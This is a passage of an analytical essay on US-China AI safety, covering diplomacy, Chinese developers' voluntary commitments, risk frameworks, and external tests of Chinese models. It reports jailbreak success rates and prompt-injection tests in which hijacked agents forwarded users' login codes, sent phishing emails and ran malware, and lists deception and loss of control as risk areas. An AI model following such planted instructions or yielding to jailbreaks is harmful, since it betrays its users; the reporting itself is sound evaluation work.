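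The diplomatic record of late 2026 does not show China as the main obstacle to coordination on safety. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says the Americans also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, but that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that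 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Xi gives up little by taking this position, because the country that is behind gains when the leader slows down. Alexander points out that a ban on building new models would also leave China free to improve its chips, so it could be in a stronger position after the ban than before it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a practical obstacle too: at least eight Chinese bodies have a stake in AI safety, but Beijing still lacks one with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. The evidence gives reason to doubt that China would accept a burdensome limit, but it does not show that China will refuse.

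### How bad losing would have to be

Some opponents of safety rules think that a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe in itself. Suppose they are right, and it would be as bad as an AI disaster. The United States then does well only if it wins and its own AI is safe. If it has an 80% chance of winning and a 10% chance of disaster after that, its chance of a good outcome is:

80% × 90% = 72%

A safety rule that lowered the chance of winning to 79% would still be worth having if it reduced the chance of disaster from 10% to below about 8.9%, since 79% × 91.1% is also 72%. If losing to China would be less terrible than a disaster, a smaller reduction would be enough. So even the most hawkish view of China does not rule out safety laws. On that view, a law must reduce the risk of disaster enough to make up for the delay it causes, and for a delay of a few days a small reduction would do. Nobody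 has measured how much SB 53 reduces the risk, however, and a law that mainly requires documents and tests may not reduce it by much.

The more burdensome a safety measure is, the harder it is to avoid asking what losing the race would mean. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It objects that racing increases the risk of disaster, may bring less advantage than its supporters expect, and makes the other side more likely to race. If so, racing may not serve even a country's own interests.

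### Using competition to argue for safety

Competition with China can also be a reason to have safety rules. The simplest argument is that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased weights, which Alexander calls the strictest existing AI cybersecurity rule. A reporting requirement is weaker than a security standard, but it makes neglect harder to hide. Alexander also notes that tracking the location of chips, which safety advocates want for monitoring a future pause, would help catch smugglers now.

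Alexander finds it odd that some people who call safety rules a gift to China also favour selling it chips. He cites IFP's estimate that large chip exports would cut the American compute advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. The fall from tenfold to 9.8-fold under safety rules would be trivial by comparison.

Another version of the argument is about public trust. In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2025) argues that China can order people to use AI, but the United States has to persuade them. She cites surveys in which 83% of people in China and 39% in the United States saw AI products as more beneficial than harmful. She also cites a survey in which 81% of respondents said they would trust AI more if laws governed it. She wants the federal government to set standards first and then preempt conflicting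 state laws.

Polls about trust are a poor guide to what people will use, and the Chinese figure may reflect optimism about technology more than regulation. Dorsey's examples are mostly about chatbots that harm children, and fixing those chatbots would not require a law on catastrophic risk. Still, unlike the usual China argument, hers appeals to the Republicans who rejected preemption in 2025.

The most ambitious version is an agreement that each side can check. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that governments could verify rules for AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of checks for large-scale AI. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss methods based on oversight,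 proof and infrastructure, but say that some are much less mature than others. Their group includes Chinese, American and European researchers, among them Ó hÉigeartaigh.

Proposals for using such checks differ greatly in scale. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict large training runs and dangerous research until developers can build superintelligence safely. The Institute for Progress wants the US government to use its existing dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying a later deal. It notes that in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to build the capacity for an internationally coordinated slowdown.

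Time may be the hardest constraint. The Council on Foreign Relations calls it "the enemy of action" in its response to Anthropic's proposal for a slowdown that each side could verify. Asia Society expects even modest arrangements between the two governments, such as channels between their technical experts, to take at least one to two years.

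## What Chinese developers have promised on safety

Any deal between the two governments would have to change what Chinese developers build and publish. Some Chinese developers have already made voluntary safety promises. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the first, at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

### Seoul and the promise to stop

Sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit.

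Signatories of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable, and to explain how they chose them. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. But nobody can enforce these promises, and each company picks its own thresholds, so it could choose ones that its models are unlikely to reach.

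Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* counted three Chinese signatories by the spring of 2025, after MiniMax and 01.AI joined Zhipu. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed.

### The commitments of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the China AI Industry Alliance (2024), including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine. The alliance is an industry body guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and works closely with the ministry's think tank, CAICT.

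The first of the six commitments is to name a leader responsible for safety, set up a specialised team to assess risks, and manage those risks throughout a model's development and use. The same commitment includes defining "realistic safety risk baselines" and taking "appropriate safety measures" when releasing open-source models, but the commitments don't explain either phrase.

Under the second clause, experts red-team each model, attacking it to find weaknesses, before the company releases or updates it. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. Such tests should catch a model that gives bad medical advice, but the clause does not require companies to test whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent.

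In the third commitment, on data, companies promise to look for poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted examples in the training data, and to encrypt users' data and control access to it. The fourth, on infrastructure, is to regularly try to break into their own systems and to have a plan for handling incidents. The fifth, on transparency, is to disclose their safety measures and tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks. The sixth is to research newer risks, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

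Singer finds some of the wording identical to the Seoul text and thinks Seoul directly inspired it. On the points that would limit a developer most, however, the two are far apart:

| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Required, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" baselines, undefined |
| Published safety framework | Required by February 2025 | Not required, though companies disclose "governance measures" |
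| Promise to stop | Yes, if risks stay above the thresholds | None |
| Testing | Inside and outside experts look for severe and novel threats | Experts test before each release, mainly for reliability |
| Unreleased model weights | Protect against hackers and insiders | Not mentioned, only general infrastructure security |
| Open release | Not mentioned | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Poisoned training data | Not mentioned | Detect and deal with it |

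A company could keep every promise made in December and still release a model it knew was dangerous. Singer suggests that stricter limits would have looked like overregulation when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

The promises may still lead to binding rules. Members of the same alliance drew up a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer says that work formed the basis of China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

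### What the signatories disclosed

CAICT asked the companies to report by 15 March 2025 on how their safety teams were organised and which datasets they used for testing. It pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies as examples to follow. In July a new website briefly summarised 43 practices. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found the summaries fairly generic, with little about any single company.

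The organisers also revised the text that month. They kept the first five commitments, reworded the sixth to mention misuse in high-risk situations but no longer name agents or robots, and added a seventh on international cooperation. Five more companies appeared on the website: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms company ZTE. The website still did not list Moonshot.

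It isn't clear whether DeepSeek endorsed the new version. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls DeepSeek conspicuously absent from the second round, while Concordia AI says the new signatories joined the original 17. Both could be right if the website carried over the old signatures.

A year after the commitments, CAICT wrote in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that defences for AI were still at an exploratory stage and that industry urgently needed a systematic plan of action.

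### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, had been working on the thresholds that the December text lacked. Its director, Zhou Bowen, argued in 2024 that safety should improve in step with capability, so that a graph of one against the other would be a 45-degree line. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) added a "yellow line" as an early warning before the "red line" of extreme risk. Models below the yellow line would need only basic tests.

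In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, turned this into the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written for any developer to adopt. It covers seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that escapes human control
- strategic deception
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

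A developer whose model approaches a yellow line strengthens its protections and oversight before continuing. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or release. In a biological example from *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a model crosses the red line if it makes harmful agents easier to obtain and spread. Developers check for this with standard question sets on hazardous biology and laboratory work. A high score is only indirect evidence that the model would help a real attacker.

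The laboratory applied the thresholds to 18 Chinese and foreign models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that none crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. A later update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, reports tests of newer models in five areas, leaving out biological and chemical weapons.

Version 2.0 of the framework followed in July 2026. For a model in the yellow zone, it relied on checking who the users were, filtering requests and answers, and controlling where the model ran. A developer can no longer enforce any of these measures once it publishes the weights, so the framework suited closed models better than the open models Chinese companies are best known for.

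Concordia AI and Z.ai tried to fix this in November 2026 with a companion document, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026). It tells developers to judge a model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through further training. A capability that would be acceptable in a model behind an API may therefore be too dangerous in one with published weights.

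| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with extra measures | Releases in stages, to vetted users, or through an API first |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends release and evaluates it again |

The limits are loose. Developers consider the model's abilities, who might misuse it and where it might run, and weigh these against society's capacity to cope. They reach a "holistic judgment" without any numbers, so two companies could put the same model in different zones.

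Tse and colleagues also match the amount of testing to how a model compares with the best closed models, with lighter checks for those well behind. Lighter checks make sense if an open model adds nothing to what people can already get. But an open model six months behind may be the most capable one an attacker can use unsupervised, because closed models come with filters and account bans.

### From framework to practice

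Z.ai had already staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. It gave the model first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group and through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying weights. Concordia AI is Z.ai's co-author, so the researcher is not an independent source, but the delay was a disadvantage for a company that competes by publishing quickly. Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the refusals are part of the weights, and users can remove them.

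Chinese developers have a worse record on the Seoul promise. Zhipu was due to publish its own safety framework by February 2025. AI Frontiers wrote later that year that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments, though it also called compliance elsewhere patchy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in a version from around the end of 2025, lists twelve companies with published policies. They include Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company. The November 2026 document seems to be the closest Z.ai has come to publishing a policy. It came 21 months after the deadline and recommends steps to developers in general without committing Z.ai to follow them.

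DeepSeek has disclosed some safety testing. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, it rated R1's safety as moderate without the company's filters, roughly level with GPT-4o, and higher with them. The tests mostly measured whether R1 would produce harmful or biased text, and did not measure how much it could help someone build a weapon, the main concern of the threshold policies.

All five American companies in the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute (2025) had published a framework by November 2025. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the institute could not tell how much of it they had put into practice. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, gave these overall grades:

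| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Z.ai | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− |

By December, the two best Chinese companies had the same grade as Meta and xAI. The larger gap was between three American companies and everyone else. The index rewards disclosure, so a careful company that publishes little will score poorly. In July, Zhipu, OpenAI and xAI returned the Future of Life Institute's survey, while DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not, so failing to respond was not specific to Chinese companies.

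### Why Chinese companies publish less

The best-supported explanation is that Chinese regulators ask for other things. Concordia AI reports that the tests for registering a public chatbot centre on forbidden content, discrimination and similar domestic concerns. In 2026 the internet regulator ran a campaign against unregistered models, unlabelled AI content and poisoned data, removing more than 14,000 AI products. Some developers evidently respond when officials press them. According to the regulator's account, reproduced by the law firm Merits & Tree, Alibaba improved its keyword blocking, Zhipu introduced a new model for reviewing content, and DeepSeek introduced checks for anomalies in its data. MiniMax blocked people from using AI to write viruses, which is closer to the dangers that worry frontier safety researchers.

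American developers published their first safety policies before any law required it. California's SB 53 made publication mandatory, so comparisons between American and Chinese developers from 2026 onwards partly reflect the difference between a legal requirement and a voluntary commitment.

A shortage of specialists may also be part of the reason. At the end of 2024 Concordia AI counted 24 Chinese research groups that regularly published on frontier safety, only five of them in private companies. DeepSeek reportedly had half its core researchers labelling data, so it may have had few to spare for safety work, but a shortage is a poor excuse for a company as rich as Alibaba.

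It is harder to establish that Chinese developers did not believe in the danger. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Baichuan's chief executive said artificial general intelligence could, like nuclear bombs, cause human extinction, and Moonshot's chief executive raised the possibility that a model could have its own intentions. A co-founder of StepFun signed a statement in July 2025 warning that future AI might deceive people and escape their control. None of the three companies was among the 17 signatories of December 2024. Their leaders may have sincerely believed in the danger but thought it too distant to justify slowing a release.

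Open release gives Chinese companies a commercial reason to avoid firm thresholds, because a threshold could stop them from publishing the models that bring them users. They also defend openness as a safety measure. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argued in July 2026 that AI security comes from openness, not from barriers (Popa, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, 2026). Chinese developers argue more specifically that security teams can inspect open models, modify them and use them for defence (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026).

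That is a reasonable argument for publishing many models, but it doesn't explain why a company would skip dangerous-capability tests before releasing them. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, it trained the model for biological and cyber misuse to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. A Chinese developer could run the same kind of test and publish the results with its weights.

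## How Chinese models do in safety and security tests

Chinese developers publish little about how much harm their models could do, so most of the evidence comes from outside testers. Headlines about the results tend to call a model safe or unsafe, but the tests measure four different things:

| Property | What testers do | Who suffers if the result is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Ask for help with a crime, either plainly or with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past refusals | The criminal's victims |
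| Resisting hijacking | Plant hostile instructions in an email or document that an agent will read | The agent's own user |
| Dangerous capability | Set tasks such as breaking into a simulated network | The victims of anyone who misuses the model |
| Repeating state censorship | Ask about subjects on which Beijing has an official line | Readers who trust the answer |

Political bias, compliance with harmful requests and the ability to help criminals don't have to go together. A model can repeat the Chinese government's position on Taiwan and still refuse to write malware. A model that agrees to every harmful request does limited damage if its answers are no use to a criminal.

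### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing body, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's original R1, the updated R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, most of which measured capability. Of the four American models, only gpt-oss has open weights. The figures below for login codes and political content come from Ticong (2025), *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

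| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Answered openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Tried to send a user's two-factor login codes to an attacker | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Agreed with misleading Communist Party claims, in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| Agreed with misleading Communist Party claims, in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% |

R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models against both jailbreaks and hijacking. Even so, agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

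CAISI found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The absolute difference was much smaller than this ratio suggests, because the American rate was so low. DeepSeek's models were also much more vulnerable to jailbreaking, in both relative and absolute terms.

The American models were not secure either. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a sophisticated attacker with ten attempts gets past the safeguards of tested models about half the time. A failure rate of 8% can produce much the same result. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works would be:

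1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%

This comparison is only rough, because real attempts are not independent and CAISI's 8% is a share of requests. Hijacking results look similar. NIST describes a contest in which people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against every model. American safeguards made attacks harder but did not stop persistent attackers.

### What DeepSeek found

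DeepSeek's own tests of R1 support CAISI's jailbreaking result. For the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, the company wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 across both languages. It then combined questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates and had GPT-4o judge the answers.

| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers under a jailbreak |
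|---|---|---|
| R1, weights alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filters | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3, weights alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

R1 was only slightly worse than GPT-4o on plain questions, but nearly three times as bad under attack. Being Chinese or open-weight can't be the whole explanation, because Alibaba's Qwen2.5 is both and did about as well as GPT-4o. V3 is an even better comparison because DeepSeek trained it from the same base model as R1, and it gave less than half as many unsafe answers as R1. Something in R1's later training apparently made it easier to manipulate.

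Part of the problem may be the reasoning that R1 writes before it answers. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1 without filters scored 58% for safety with its reasoning hidden and 35% with it visible. DeepSeek blames much of the low HarmBench score on copyright questions, where R1 would write out song lyrics on request. That is a fair explanation for HarmBench, but it hardly explains a rate of 85.9% on a test covering 28 kinds of harm.

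The filters made a large difference. DeepSeek's service checks each user's question against a list of keywords, then uses V3 to review the flagged conversations and determine whether to withdraw the answer. Under attack, the service rejected 87% of requests. DeepSeek advised other companies hosting R1 to build similar filters, but they are not required to.

It isn't clear how well this protection has held up. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (*Security Stress Test*, 2026) attacked V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official API, which runs on the company's own servers. The model refused every direct harmful request, including those about chemical and biological weapons, but the three attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. One was a publicly posted jailbreak for the previous model, V3.2, which worked unchanged. DeepSeek may not apply the same filters to its API as to its app, so the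 app may respond differently.

### Dangerous capabilities

Weak safeguards matter more as models become more capable. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access.

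The network had no active defenders and had a planted route in, so real targets would usually be harder. K3 did not reach the most serious level of exploit, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models reached it in an average of 20. K3 was less dangerous than its American rivals on these tests, but its safeguards never stopped it from attempting this work.

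*10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* introduces a Concordia AI platform meant to track capabilities and safeguards together. The platform covers models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and monitors risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. A model's risk score rises with its dangerous abilities and falls with the strength of its safeguards. In the first report, for the third quarter of 2025, scores for the GPT and Claude families stayed low, while scores for DeepSeek and Qwen rose and then fell. A combined score is useful for spotting trends, but it can hide whether a model is safe because it refuses harmful requests or because it isn't capable enough to help with them.

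### Censorship and state narratives

CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so the political slant it measured is in the model and not just in DeepSeek's app. The slant depends heavily on language. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model's answers matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so these numbers can't be compared with those for DeepSeek V3.1.

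*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found a similar pattern using questions drawn from Chinese-language news, with names, dates and places removed. R1 produced the most propaganda in Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China), less in Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan), and almost none in English. OpenAI's o3-mini-high produced less propaganda than R1 overall.

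NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, got a different result when it tested five Chinese models on ten false claims that pro-Beijing sources had spread in 2025. The models behaved almost identically in English and Mandarin. With ten claims, one changed answer moves a model's score by ten points, so I put more weight on the larger tests.

The slant also appears in answers about countries other than China. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* covers questions about human rights, opposition and minorities in those countries. On sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Beijing's messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, sometimes without mentioning the country the question was about. An English-speaking user could therefore encounter this messaging without asking about subjects like Tiananmen.

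The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove it. The American search company Perplexity said in February 2025 that it had retrained R1 to answer freely on subjects censored in China. Both could be right, since it is easier to stop a model from refusing questions than to change how it frames thousands of answers.

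### What open weights change

Refusals are much easier to remove when a model's weights are public, which applies equally to R1, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. AISI points out that developers also can't fix flaws found after the weights are released.

An attacker with some skill can remove an open model's refusals, so it makes little difference whether the model refuses 6% of jailbroken requests or 92%. The model's capability matters far more, because it limits what the attacker gets once the refusals are gone. Refusals still matter for people who use a model through a hosting company and can't alter it.

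Hijacking is different because the user of an agent wants it to ignore a stranger's instructions and has no reason to remove that protection. A company that downloads R1 to handle its email also gets its weakness to hijacking, and can only try to build defences around it. This is probably the CAISI result that should worry an ordinary business most.

Open weights also let others improve a model's safety. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University made a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. But nobody can make other users switch to it.

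### Objections to CAISI's results

CAISI is not a neutral evaluator. Its parent agency, NIST, says CAISI's duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and ensuring US dominance of international standards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the DeepSeek evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful about its own work, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes its warning that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations".

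Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation a political hit piece. He makes uncensored models himself, so he has a stake in the argument. He objects that CAISI used private benchmarks and did not test American models for American bias. He also says it found no backdoors or spyware in DeepSeek's weights, which matters to anyone who read the warnings as a claim about spying. His point about bias is also fair, because CAISI measured agreement with one government, which can't show which model is more biased overall.

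Hartford's further complaint, that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, is wrong because gpt-oss was one of the four, but one model is a small sample. A small test by Cisco in January 2025 suggests what a wider comparison might have found. Its researchers tried 50 harmful requests from HarmBench on R1, and all of them got through its safeguards. The success rate was 96% on Llama 3.1 405B and 26% on OpenAI's closed o1-preview. On that evidence, R1 was about as easy to jailbreak as the leading American open model of the time.

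The most serious technical objection is that raw weights behave differently from a hosted service. For the same model, DeepSeek reported figures of 85.9% for the raw weights and 4.3% for the hosted service. CAISI's method could only have produced a figure like the first, so it was suitable for judging what a company gets when it downloads R1, but not for judging DeepSeek's app.

The finding that R1 is weak against jailbreaks is still well supported, because DeepSeek also measured the weakness despite having an incentive to report a better result. The finding of political slant also holds up, because several groups reached it using different questions. The hijacking result depends more on CAISI alone. I find it credible given how easily others manipulated the same models, but I have less confidence in the exact figure of 12 times. The evidence does not support treating these as faults of Chinese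 models in general.

### How newer Chinese models compare

By July 2026, CAISI had found large differences between Chinese models. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking methods it tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. Against attacks that an automated system tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models in the test but not as long as the closed American ones. These results are a big improvement on R1's.

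GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop a working exploit without stating a malicious purpose. Security researchers also develop exploits for legitimate reasons, so refusing would not always be right. The model answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

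Progress has been uneven. V4-Pro, released only two months before GLM-5.2, failed almost completely in Struppek and colleagues' tests. CAISI published only capability and cost results from its evaluation of V4-Pro, so those results don't show whether DeepSeek had improved on R1.

The comparison with American models is also still uneven, because CAISI ran the safeguard tests with the American companies' external filters on but ran GLM-5.2 without any, as someone hosting it might. Some of the gap in biology may therefore come from GLM-5.2's lack of filters, which a careful host could add.

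## China's AI safety bodies and binding rules

Two government institutes, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain, produced much of the public evidence on how safe Chinese models are. China's declared counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025 as a network of eight existing institutions. It does not test models itself and has no authority over developers. Binding rules for Chinese developers come from the government, mostly the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and deal mainly with what a chatbot may say.

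### How CnAISDA began

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how a small group of well-connected Chinese academics then set out to create an equivalent. During 2024, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be competing for the role, and some already claimed it on their websites.

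That November, nine countries and the EU held the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. China was not a member, though some Chinese experts attended part of it. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) could not establish whether the organisers had kept China out or China had just been slow to set up an institute that could join.

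CnAISDA held its launch on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit, on the day of Vice-President Vance's speech there. It had eight members:

| Type | Members |
|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| State-backed laboratories | Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute |
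| Think tanks under the industry ministry | CAICT, CCID |

CCID is the surprising member, since it has little connection to AI and mostly supports industry bodies such as the semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues think it may be there to provide administrative help or to represent industry. Representing industry would fit the AI association's Chinese name, which describes a research network for "development and safety", while the English name puts safety first.

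Several people behind CnAISDA have warned strongly about AI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, co-wrote an article in *Science* warning of an irreversible loss of human control. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has briefed the UN Security Council on the risk of extinction. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, has been the association's main public voice, though its website did not list her. Yao, Xue and Fu all work at Tsinghua, and the association uses the university's address and telephone number.

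CnAISDA claimed government backing at its launch, but no official publicly confirmed this until July 2025. That month, according to Concordia AI, Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that the institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". It is still unclear what that support consists of.

Huo was speaking at the association's first big event since Paris, a three-hour session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio took part, and the organisers released the revised voluntary company commitments. But later in 2025 AI Frontiers, in an article by the same three authors as the longer study, reported that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Its website was only in English, so it was presumably addressing mainly foreigners.

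Talking to Americans had meanwhile become harder. In March 2025 Washington put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or giving it technology. Scientists may still talk with BAAI, but it is hard to know when a technical conversation becomes a transfer of technology, so cautious institutions will probably stay away.

### Comparison with the British and American institutes

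| | CnAISDA | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Network of eight institutions | Part of a government department | Part of NIST, a government agency |
| Tests models itself | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can order a developer to hand over a model | No | No | No |
| Can block a release | No | No | No |

The difference in legal power is smaller than people often assume, because American and British developers give the institutes early access to their models voluntarily, and President Trump's order of June 2026 did not change that. But the two institutes have technical staff, and together they could test Kimi K3's hacking skills within days of its release. An association without employees cannot do such testing.

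China's CAC can keep a product off the market, which neither CAISI nor the British institute can do, but it tests for different things than they do.

### Where China's testing happens

Three of CnAISDA's members, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and BAAI, evaluate models themselves. Singer and colleagues write that these members' tests range from checking whether a model damages China's national image to checking whether it would help someone make dangerous chemicals, and that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

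Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the most. It tested models against its yellow and red lines using Inspect, software that the British institute developed and released for free, so foreign researchers can follow its methods fairly easily. The laboratory's projects to make models safer include one that tries to prove mathematically that code written by an AI agent does what it should, and another that trains a model to reason about safety before it answers. Huo singled out the laboratory's 45-degree principle as a leading Chinese example of thinking on frontier safety.

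The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng directs, does similar work for the city of Beijing and appears to test Chinese models. People often call it Beijing-AISI, so it is easy to confuse with the national body. The institute is not a member of CnAISDA, although Zeng is one of the association's experts.

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, may matter more than any of these, because regulators can turn its documents into requirements. In January 2025 it published a draft plan covering 24 existing and future standards. Concordia AI found that the plan included standards on loss of control, testing and agent safety, along with a proposed guide to building guardrails, though it was unclear whether anyone had started writing it. A newer committee under the industry ministry planned to finish its own standards on related subjects in two to three years.

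### What a company must do before launching a chatbot

China first regulated AI to control information. It issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and on deepfakes in 2022. Its measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies must assess the safety of any service that could shape public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots, and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 services.

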